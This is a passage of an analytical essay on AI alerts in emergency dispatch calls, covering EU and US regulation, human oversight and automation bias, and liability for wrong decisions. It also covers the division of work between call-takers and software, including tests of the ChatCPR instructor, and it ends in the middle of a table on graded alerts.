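Warnings about over-reliance could also make people trust a system too little. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but does not mention relying too little on the system, so a provider could try to comply by encouraging people to distrust its product. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred to tolerate some human errors rather than let machines take over decisions.

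In emergency calls, that preference suits alerts that lower the level of response much better than alerts that raise it. A stern warning about automation bias might have made the Copenhagen dispatchers miss more cardiac arrests.

Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or look for signs of inattention in decision times.

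They add that it may be unclear what the unbiased decision would have been, as in recruitment, where people can disagree about what counts as a fair selection. This is much less of a problem with cardiac arrest, because hospital and ambulance records usually show whether the patient's heart had stopped.

The best reply to these objections is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier favour this reading, under which a provider must take measures that make automation bias less likely and cannot just issue a warning and assume that it works. They also want the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies.

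Emergency calls offer an unusually good way to test such measures. A service could hide some alerts at random, as in the Copenhagen trial, and compare call-takers' decisions with and without them. Over many calls, this would show whether call-takers relied too much on the alerts, even if nobody could prove it in a single call, and whether they had begun to ignore more of the correct ones. Regulators could then enforce the clause in practice, although courts might still read it more narrowly.

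Complying with the AI Act may not be enough to satisfy data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated even if a trained person has formal power to change it. If call-takers accepted nearly every nurse-line prompt, a court might treat the prompt as the real decision.

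### The American exemption for decision-support software

In 2016, the US Congress decided that some software that advises health professionals should not count as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets this exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify.

| Criterion for the exemption | Does a cardiac arrest alert meet it? |
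|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring systems | Uncertain. A transcript resembles ordinary medical information, but analysing the sound of a voice or breathing might not qualify |
| It displays or analyses medical information about a patient | Probably, since callers describe symptoms |
| It gives a health professional recommendations, without a specific diagnosis or directive | Probably not |
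| The professional can independently review the basis for the advice and does not rely primarily on it | No, because there is too little time |

The FDA's examples of medical devices include software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a health professional. This example is very close to a cardiac arrest alert. The FDA considers the software a device because it produces a specific diagnosis or directive and supports a time-critical decision.

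*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the FDA relaxed the guidance on 6 January 2026, when it replaced the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*, the agency removed most of the language that automatically disqualified time-critical software under the third criterion. It now considers time pressure mainly when deciding whether a user can review the advice independently. The National Law Review noted that one of the old statements remained, perhaps by mistake. On 29 January, the FDA issued a corrected version that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions.

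These changes do little to help makers of cardiac arrest alerts. The FDA still holds that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks does not meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

Experiments on time pressure give that last claim only mixed support. The FDA's conclusion does not depend on it, because a call-taker with seconds to respond cannot study how a model works, even if they are good at resisting automation bias.

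Better explanations would solve only part of the problem. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of its purpose, inputs, development and testing, which a call-taker could learn before a shift. But the FDA also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected information, which the call-taker could review only during the call.

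The regulatory status of nurse-line prompts is less clear. The FDA would not enforce device rules against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain to a health professional, provided it meets the other criteria. It would still regulate similar software for back pain after an injury or in another emergency. A vendor could argue that nurse-line prompts concern only minor complaints, but the software has to assess every call to find the minor ones, and its most dangerous error is to classify a serious call as minor.

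### Call-takers who are not clinicians

The exemption covers only software that advises health care professionals. The FDA defines these as people whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care, such as nurses, physicians and pharmacists. Many American call-takers do not fit this description. Some have certificates in emergency medical dispatch, but these do not necessarily authorize them to administer health care. A call-taker who coaches CPR comes closer to administering it, so there is some room to argue that the definition applies.

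Software that issues cardiac arrest alerts fails to qualify for the exemption whether or not the call-taker is a health professional. If the call-taker is not one, the software fails the third criterion, and if the call-taker is a nurse, it still fails the fourth because of the time pressure. The call-taker's status matters more for prompts that a vendor presents as non-urgent. The same product might plausibly qualify for the exemption in a centre staffed by nurses but not in one staffed by police call-takers.

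Software that does not qualify for the exemption can still be legal and may not have to meet every device rule. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements against some kinds of software. A vendor could also argue that its product only helps allocate ambulances and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That argument would be difficult to make if the product displays "Suspect cardiac arrest", but easier if it only suggests a nurse line.

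The FDA's criteria concern the software and its intended user, so they do not impose the duties that Article 26 does. A product could meet them and still be used in a centre that gives call-takers no training in when to reject its advice.

### State and local rules, and the United Kingdom

States, cities and professional bodies can fill part of that gap. Seattle's surveillance ordinance is a local example, although the city did not apply it to the nurse-line prompts. Many states set minimum training requirements for call-takers, and APCO and NENA publish standards for 911 centres. Such rules can affect how call-takers use an alert even if they do not mention AI. For example, if a protocol requires the call-taker to ask about consciousness and breathing, they must still ask when a nurse-line prompt appears.

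The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the AI Act does not govern how a British ambulance service uses alerts on its own calls. In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose can fall under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. As in the EU, this depends largely on whether the provider intends the software to help diagnose or treat patients.

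Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A call-taker who questions the caller before accepting a nurse-line prompt would probably provide such involvement, but might not if they accepted every prompt without reading it.

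## Who answers for a wrong decision

Seattle's fire department says its dispatchers have final authority over every call. That establishes who may decide, but if a patient is harmed, it leaves open who caused the harm, who deserves blame and who pays compensation. These can be different people.

### One ignored alert and one wrong transfer

Two invented calls show how the answers can differ. In the first, a man finds his brother on the garage floor and says he is "breathing funny". The system correctly displays the alert "Suspect cardiac arrest". The call-taker thinks the brother is drunk, sends an ordinary ambulance and gives no CPR instructions, and the brother dies.

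| Question | Call-taker | Emergency service | Software provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had authority? | Could have sent the full response | Chose the software, the training and usually the threshold | None over this call |
| Who caused the harm? | Delayed CPR, if CPR would have saved him | Contributed if training was poor | Hardly, unless the alert was easy to overlook |
| Who is to blame? | Depends on whether a careful colleague would have asked about the breathing | To blame if it knew that staff ignored correct alerts and did nothing | Little, if it disclosed how often alerts are false |
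| Who pays? | Rarely | Usually, if anyone does | Only if the product was defective |

In the second call, a woman reports nausea and a sore jaw. The software suggests the nurse line, and the call-taker transfers her without asking about chest pain. She is having a heart attack, and the delay damages her heart.

| Question | Call-taker | Emergency service | Software provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had authority? | Could have refused the prompt | Decided which calls may go to a nurse | None over this call, but designed the prompt |
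| Who caused the harm? | Made the transfer | Contributed if managers pressed for more transfers | Contributed by giving wrong advice |
| Who is to blame? | To blame for skipping a question that the protocol required | To blame if it never checked what happened to transferred callers | To blame if it knew of such errors and hid or ignored them |
| Who pays? | Rarely | Often, sometimes with the nurse line's operator | Possibly, if the error shows a defect |

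A person can cause harm without being fully to blame for it. If the woman had denied any chest pain, the call-taker would still have made the transfer that delayed her treatment, but would deserve much less blame for the delay.

In the first call, it is also hard to prove that the wrong decision caused the brother's death. Only about 12% of European patients survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so he would probably have died even with prompt CPR. Some courts require proof that he would more likely than not have survived, and they may reject the family's claim. Others compensate for a lost chance of survival. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%.

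### Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

In Copenhagen, the alert comes about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognize a cardiac arrest on their own, which gives them time to ask one question and hear the answer. Philosophers disagree about how much blame a person can bear for a decision made in so little time.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. The operator of a machine normally answers for it as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. The owner of a candle is responsible if it burns the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

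Learning machines disrupt this division because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility fairly. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Having an expert verify each diagnosis would close this gap in responsibility, but the software is needed only because no expert is available.

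That objection has less force in an emergency call, because a call-taker is already on the line. But in 20 seconds the call-taker can only ask questions to check the patient's condition, and cannot find out why the alert appeared. They therefore have some control over the response and almost none over the software.

The gap is also smaller for the emergency service than Matthias's argument implies. The Copenhagen researchers trained their model on old calls and knew roughly how often it would err before they used it live. Matthias is right that an error rate cannot guarantee that a particular output is correct. But whoever sets the threshold knowingly accepts a certain number of missed cardiac arrests and false alerts, and can answer for that choice even if nobody could have predicted the error in one call.

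In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries about the opposite problem, in which people blame someone who had little control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and a newspaper headline soon blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. She argues that the focus on the operators hid the decisions of the people who had designed and run the plant, though she does not deny that the operators made mistakes.

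The ignored cardiac arrest alert fits this pattern closely. The software worked as designed, and the last mistake was visibly the call-taker's. Elish describes a similar logic in autopilot certification, where an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot's error counts as a malfunction. A provider could likewise say that it displayed the alert in time, whether or not 20 seconds was long enough to act on it.

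Responsibility for a wrong nurse-line prompt is less clear. Elish contrasts her main cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Call-takers can sometimes discover that a prompt is wrong by asking another question, so they may be blamed even though the error started in the software.

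Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Lawsuits may well target someone other than whoever the public blames. Pamela Hogan's estate, for example, sued the city of Seattle and its ambulance contractor.

### Whether control has to rest with the call-taker

Philosophers writing about autonomous weapons have proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. First, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, even when circumstances change. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

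Software that misses a description of gasping because of the caller's accent fails the first condition in that call. The second condition can be met well before the call. A medical director who knows the error rates, sets the threshold and answers for the results may have more meaningful control than a call-taker who sees only three words on a screen.

This account also explains how an organization of competent people can end up with nobody properly responsible for a decision. The engineers may know the software's weaknesses but regard each decision as the call-taker's, while the call-takers may accept that the decisions are theirs without knowing those weaknesses. Training call-takers would help, but it has to happen before the shift because nobody can learn a system's limits in 20 seconds. A service could also satisfy the second condition only on paper, by naming a director who never looks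 at the results.

Green (2021) goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, arguing that relying on the person at the screen can make matters worse. He examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. He concludes that the policies give governments a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto frontline staff.

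In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use such a poor tool.

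According to Green, agencies can also praise an algorithm when it seems to work and call it mere advice when it fails. Seattle's fire department is open to this criticism because it has credited the prompts with more transfers while stressing that dispatchers decide.

The evidence from dispatch only partly supports Green's pessimism about overrides. They did more harm than good in the Swedish trial but were usually right in Copenhagen. Green would keep human oversight but not rely on it as the main safeguard. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm for important decisions in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and then obtain public approval before adopting it. In Seattle, the argument about nurse-line prompts would then have taken place before any caller depended on them. The privacy lawyer Jevan Hutson takes a similar view. In Tech Policy Lab's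 *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle’s AI use in 911 calls* (2026), he does not categorically oppose AI in 911 calls but criticizes governance that does not match the stakes.

In practice, some evidence comes only from live use, as it did in Copenhagen. Green proposes laboratory experiments before adoption. These could catch some problems, but approval might still have to begin with a limited trial.

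### The case for a named decision-maker

Even so, someone has to decide during the call. An ambulance has to leave within minutes, and the call-taker is the person who can ask another question or hear the patient talking in the background. A named person can also explain the decision afterwards, which Matthias treats as part of being responsible. If everyone shared responsibility equally, each might assume that someone else would check. Feeling accountable may also encourage people to check, as it seemed to among pilots in a simulated cockpit.

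These reasons support giving the call-taker authority more strongly than they support making the call-taker bear all the blame. It would be fairer to compare the decision with what a trained colleague could have done in the same 20 seconds with the same information. By that standard, a call-taker who closes every alert unread is at fault, but one who asks about the patient's breathing and receives a misleading answer is not. The service remains answerable for training, staffing and the alert threshold, and the provider for errors it could have foreseen or failed to disclose.

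### Compensation in the United States

No court appears to have ruled on an AI alert in an emergency call, so any claim would rely on older rules. An employer is generally liable for negligence by its staff at work. However, many states allow claims against public 911 centres only for gross negligence (a serious departure from reasonable care) or deliberate misconduct.

California protects emergency rescue personnel from liability unless they act in bad faith or with gross negligence. In *Eastburn v. Regional Fire Protection Authority* (2003), the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a family's claim over the handling of a 911 call because the family had not alleged conduct that amounted to either.

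Ignoring one cardiac arrest alert would rarely be gross negligence when four out of five such alerts are false. A family might have a stronger case against a service that knew for months that its staff were dismissing alerts unread. But an ordinary mistake by a call-taker could leave the patient without compensation, even if everyone agreed who had made it.

Washington allows more claims. The state has given up most of its immunity, but under its public duty doctrine, a claimant must show that the government owed a duty to the claimant individually and not just to the public. Its courts have applied this doctrine to several 911 calls.

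| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beal v. City of Seattle* (1998) | An operator told a woman that police would come. Her estranged husband killed her while she waited | The claim could proceed because she may have relied on the assurance |
| *Cummins v. Lewis County* (2006) | A man reported a heart attack and hung up. His widow claimed that the centre had failed to send medical aid | The claim failed because nobody had assured him of help |
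| *Munich v. Skagit Emergency Communications Center* (2012) | An operator said that a deputy was on the way but gave the call too low a priority. A neighbour killed the caller | The claim could proceed even though the assurance was true |
| *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023) | Crews responding to a heart attack went to the wrong building first | The doctrine did not bar the claim, because the city had a duty to respond with reasonable care |

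Under *Cummins* and *Munich*, a centre can become liable by promising help, which gives it an odd incentive to promise nothing. Under *Norg*, such promises matter less once the city has begun to respond to an individual caller. That would probably help the brother's family in the first invented call. The woman in the second would have to show that the city still owed her reasonable care when it transferred her to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance. That argument is plausible but untested. Hogan's estate settled with the ambulance contractor, so no court decided that part of the dispute.

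A claim against the software provider would raise different problems. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and the provider could argue that the call-taker's decision was the real cause. Washington also protects telecommunications companies and some suppliers of 911 data unless they are grossly negligent. It is unclear whether this protection would cover an AI vendor.

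### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A patient has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the provider was careless.

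The court would ask whether the software was as safe as people are entitled to expect. One wrong nurse-line prompt would not prove a defect, because even a good system makes errors. A claim would be stronger if, for example, the software missed heart attacks far more often in callers with an accent. The ignored alert was correct, so the family in that case would have to prove some other defect, such as a message that was too easy to overlook.

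The directive helps patients who cannot inspect the software. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider fails to comply. It must also presume one if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, failing to meet its oversight requirements could therefore support a compensation claim. The provider can try to rebut these presumptions.

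A call-taker's mistake does not reduce what the provider owes the patient if a defect also contributed to the harm. This limits the legal effect of a moral crumple zone, although the provider may recover part of the money from the ambulance service. The service can count as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use. Otherwise, claims against it for poor training or a careless decision depend on national law. The European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

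Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date in December 2026. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Two patients harmed by the same software, for example one in Denmark and one in Germany, could therefore be in different legal positions for a time.

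### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

There are no rulings on AI alerts in emergency calls, so experiments about clinicians offer the closest evidence of how jurors might react. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer in March 2020. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. After exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks, the analysis covered 1,356 people.

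Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries consist of laypeople. Higher ratings in the table mean participants considered the decision more reasonable.

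| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the high dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave the high dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

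The paper prints the second rating by German physicians as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.

In 2020, the AI's agreement with the physician raised the rating by 1.22 points for both the standard dose (5.77 − 4.55) and the high dose (5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised it by only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. Participants therefore gave more weight to agreement with the AI than to standard care.

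In the American repeat, the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points. Differences in the samples, the wording of the question or changing attitudes to AI could explain the smaller effect. Among German adults, the AI's agreement added 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the high one.

The ratings do not directly predict verdicts, because participants read a short scenario, heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case. Jurors might also be more forgiving of a call-taker, who has a 20-second deadline that the physician did not have.

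A study of radiologists' liability is closer to the case of an ignored alert, because it also involves a condition that the AI found and the person missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented a hypothetical case to more than 1,300 participants, who viewed radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that this could leave radiologists in a worse legal position than if they had not used AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that participants who learned the AI's error rates judged the radiologists less severely.

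Bernstein's group later tested whether mock jurors would be less likely to fault a radiologist who reviewed a scan twice. In both versions of the case, AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was none. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when he or she reviewed the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when there were two reviews. AJMC (2026) notes that the study cannot predict real verdicts and did not test cases in which the AI missed the abnormality.

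### What a logged alert does to the evidence

Without an alert, a lawsuit over a missed cardiac arrest depends on what the caller said and what the call-taker should have understood. If the software gave a correct warning, the log adds evidence of that warning and the exact second it appeared. The family's lawyer can then argue both that a careful person would have noticed the gasping and that the call-taker apparently ignored the warning.

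Hindsight makes this evidence especially powerful. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about malpractice lawsuits, on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. Jurors who know the patient's heart had stopped may likewise struggle to imagine how "breathing funny" sounded to someone who did not know.

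Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of ignored alerts. Of the Copenhagen alerts that would have changed the response, only about one in 29 concerned a cardiac arrest. A family might sue over that one, but no one sues when a dispatcher rightly declines to send a physician to someone who has fainted. The log can correct this if the service keeps it in full and the court sees how often alerts were false. Bernstein's results on error rates suggest that jurors would take that rate into account.

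Call-takers who expect a lawsuit may start to follow alerts they have good reason to doubt. This can happen if they apply the cost rule for alerts to the harm they would face themselves instead of the effects on patients. When an alert that contradicts the call-taker has a 3.4% chance of being right, following it is safer for the call-taker if ignoring a correct alert would hurt them more than about 28 times as much as acting on a false one. If sending the full response to a real arrest does only 10 times as much good as a needless response does harm, the call-taker should ignore the alert. But a call-taker who thinks a lawsuit is 50 times as bad as a complaint about a wasted ambulance will follow it anyway. Seattle's promise not to penalize dispatchers who ignore prompts removes only part of this pressure, because it does not bind a court.

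Fear of a lawsuit could make call-takers either too reluctant or too willing to accept nurse-line prompts. Refusing a prompt sends an ambulance, which rarely leads to a claim, so a cautious call-taker might refuse too often. But a call-taker who wrongly transfers a caller can use the logged prompt as an excuse. In the 2020 experiment, participants judged a harmful departure from standard care more leniently if the AI had recommended it. Call-takers who expect the same leniency may accept prompts they would otherwise have questioned.

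No study appears to have measured whether logging changes what call-takers do. A service could compare their decisions before and after it starts keeping logs, or before and after a widely reported lawsuit. The logs could also shift blame away from individual call-takers. If they show that most staff had ignored correct alerts for a year and that managers never responded, the brother's death looks much less like one person's mistake.

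## Ways to design the alert and divide the decision

A call-taker can fairly be held responsible only for the part of the decision that the service leaves to them, and services can divide the decision in several ways. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a widely cited framework for comparing these divisions. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, which applies the framework to farm robots, lists four stages of a task that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The Copenhagen software handled much of the first two stages by transcribing the call and estimating the probability of a cardiac arrest, while the dispatcher remained responsible for the other two.

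Within each stage, automation can range from level 1, at which a person does everything, to level 10, at which the machine acts alone. At level 4, the machine suggests one option and the person can choose another. According to *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a level 5 machine carries out its preferred action once the user approves, and a level 6 machine gives the user a limited time to veto it.

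Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens judge a design mainly by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors are. Critics object that a single scale of automation wrongly implies that more automation means less human control. A live transcript, for example, automates a lot of work but may give the call-taker more control over the call.

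### Five ways to divide the decision

The table places five arrangements for cardiac arrest alerts on the scale. The levels are approximate.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Correct alert | False alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only (level 4) | Call-taker | Helps only if the call-taker accepts it | The call-taker rejects it or sends a needless response | The call-taker works alone and may find the silence reassuring |
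| Prompt to ask one question (level 4 for the question, level 1 for the response) | Call-taker | The caller's answer may reveal the arrest | Costs a few seconds | The call-taker has only the protocol's questions |
| Alert that also goes to a second person (level 4) | Call-taker, or a supervisor if the service allows it | The second listener may catch what the first missed | Takes up two people's time | Nobody else joins the call |
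| Automatic dispatch that the call-taker can cancel (level 6) | Software, unless the call-taker steps in | The ambulance leaves at once, but CPR still depends on the call-taker | The ambulance leaves unless the call-taker cancels it | The call-taker dispatches as usual |
| Machine that instructs the caller (level 7 or higher) | Software, unless someone can interrupt it | The caller hears CPR instructions at once | The caller may compress the chest of someone whose heart is beating | The call-taker gives the instructions, perhaps with less practice |

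A prompt to ask a question suits alerts that are usually false, because asking takes far fewer resources than sending an ambulance. Instead of "Suspect cardiac arrest", the screen might read "Ask the caller to say 'now' at each breath". The call-taker can ask this even if they doubt the alert. Gram and colleagues' before-and-after study of protocol training gives some support to on-screen reminders.

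The benefit of a second listener depends on that person forming an independent opinion. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, pairs missed about as many events as people working alone. A supervisor who joins a call after hearing "it's probably a faint" may add equally little. Having the supervisor listen before learning the call-taker's view would take little time. The Copenhagen software flagged about 12 calls a day, so listening to each for two minutes would take about 24 minutes a day. No study of emergency calls appears to have tested this arrangement.

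Automatic dispatch sends extra help even when a busy call-taker does nothing, whereas an alert that only gives advice does not. In Copenhagen, dispatchers would have had to cancel only about three false upgrades a day. But they might also have cancelled help for the 54 arrests they did not recognize, and someone would still have had to start CPR instructions for those patients.

The same default would be dangerous for alerts that lower the level of response. If software transferred callers to a nurse line unless someone objected, a call-taker too busy to object would leave a seriously ill caller without an ambulance. In the EU, data protection law could also restrict such transfers.

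### ChatCPR and machines that instruct the caller

Early attempts to have software coach CPR went badly. *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* reports a February 2023 test in which four voice assistants were each given eight spoken queries about CPR. Only 4 of the 32 responses gave spoken CPR instructions. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in which the bystander was unsure whether the victim was breathing. In 5 of 10 attempts, the chatbot never asked for the address.

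ChatCPR, an open-source system, has done far better in tests. Nimit Desai and colleagues presented it in *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Instructor* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2026). According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, the researchers first tested general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in simulated emergencies. On average, the models covered 90% of the basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, but only 70% of a fuller list that included letting the chest rise between compressions. The team then built ChatCPR from dispatcher training materials and corrected its failures until it scored 100% on both lists.

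Next, they compared it with dispatchers on 12 recorded 911 calls.

| Share of steps covered | Dispatchers | ChatCPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | 85% | 100% |
| Fuller list | 63% | 99% |

John Ayers, one of the researchers, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that the comparison was blind and that the system failed only one item in one call, when it asked about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order. Some of the largest gaps were in telling the caller to fetch a defibrillator and to let the chest recoil fully.

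The result is encouraging for the wording of instructions, but it provides little evidence about how ChatCPR would handle the harder parts of a call. The dispatchers in all 12 recordings had already given CPR instructions, so the comparison did not test whether ChatCPR would recognize an arrest that a dispatcher misses. It also did not test whether ChatCPR would withhold compressions from someone who had only fainted. Because the calls were recorded, ChatCPR's instructions could not confuse the callers or change what they did next.

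The checklist may also favour the software, because the software's developers had corrected it against such criteria. A dispatcher who hears a caller counting compressions at the right speed has little reason to explain the speed. Covering more steps does not necessarily produce better compressions, particularly if a frightened caller has to listen to longer instructions.

Twelve calls are also too few to rule out serious errors. If a system made such an error in a share *e* of calls, the chance of seeing none in 12 would be (1 − *e*)¹², which stays above 5% until *e* reaches about 22%. A system that makes a serious error in one call in five could therefore still get a perfect score on the basic steps.

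The developers call for real-world trials, integration with 911 systems and human oversight. Ayers suggests that ChatCPR could support dispatchers as "a kind of coach's coach". It would then show the next instruction on the screen for the call-taker to read out, which would return the arrangement to level 4. The call-taker could skip a step that didn't fit the situation and would keep practising the instructions for when the software fails.

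### Whether a person and a machine do better together

Arrangements that leave the call-taker in charge assume that a person can correct the machine's mistakes without changing its correct answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested a general version of this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by combining 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

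They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation on average.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Human and AI together, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
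| The same, when the AI alone was better than the human alone | −0.54 |
| The same, when the human alone was better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better than they were, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro's team cites experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI with 73% accuracy helped people with two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's own accuracy. With photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro's team suspects that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

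In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers did better with the software's advice than alone, but would have done better still by always following it. This fits the pattern for an AI that performs better than the people it advises.

Whether software or dispatchers are better at identifying cardiac arrests depends on how much worse it is to miss an arrest than to suspect one wrongly. At the Copenhagen error rates, the software would miss about 83 fewer arrests than dispatchers but raise about 3,694 more false suspicions. Judged by these counts alone, the software is better only if one missed arrest is as bad as more than 44 false suspicions (3,694/83). A service that considers a missed arrest 20 times as bad as a false suspicion would therefore favor its dispatchers, while one that considers it 100 times as bad would favor the software.

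Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

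Both analyses point towards dividing the task between the person and the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Division may not have caused the improvement, since researchers may have divided the work in tasks that suited it. For emergency calls, this evidence gives modest support to letting software choose a question or supply CPR wording while the call-taker judges the answers.

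Neither analysis justifies removing the call-taker. The effects varied greatly between experiments, which mostly measured a single outcome such as accuracy. Someone also has to find the address, calm the caller and notice if the patient starts talking. But the results do show that adding a person does not always improve a decision. A service that relies on call-takers to catch the software's errors should test how reliably they catch them.

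### Graded alerts and different thresholds

A graded alert shows how likely an arrest is instead of giving the same message every time. The grade is useful only if the software is more confident when it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all correct 66% of the time but differed in this respect. It measured this with the AUC, here the probability that an AI is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An increase of 0.1 in the AUC multiplied by about 1.5 the odds that a participant would outperform both the AI and their own unaided score. It also raised accuracy relative to the better of the two by about 2 percentage points.

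The illustrative thresholds for the Copenhagen software give an idea of what two grades could look like.

| Grade | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
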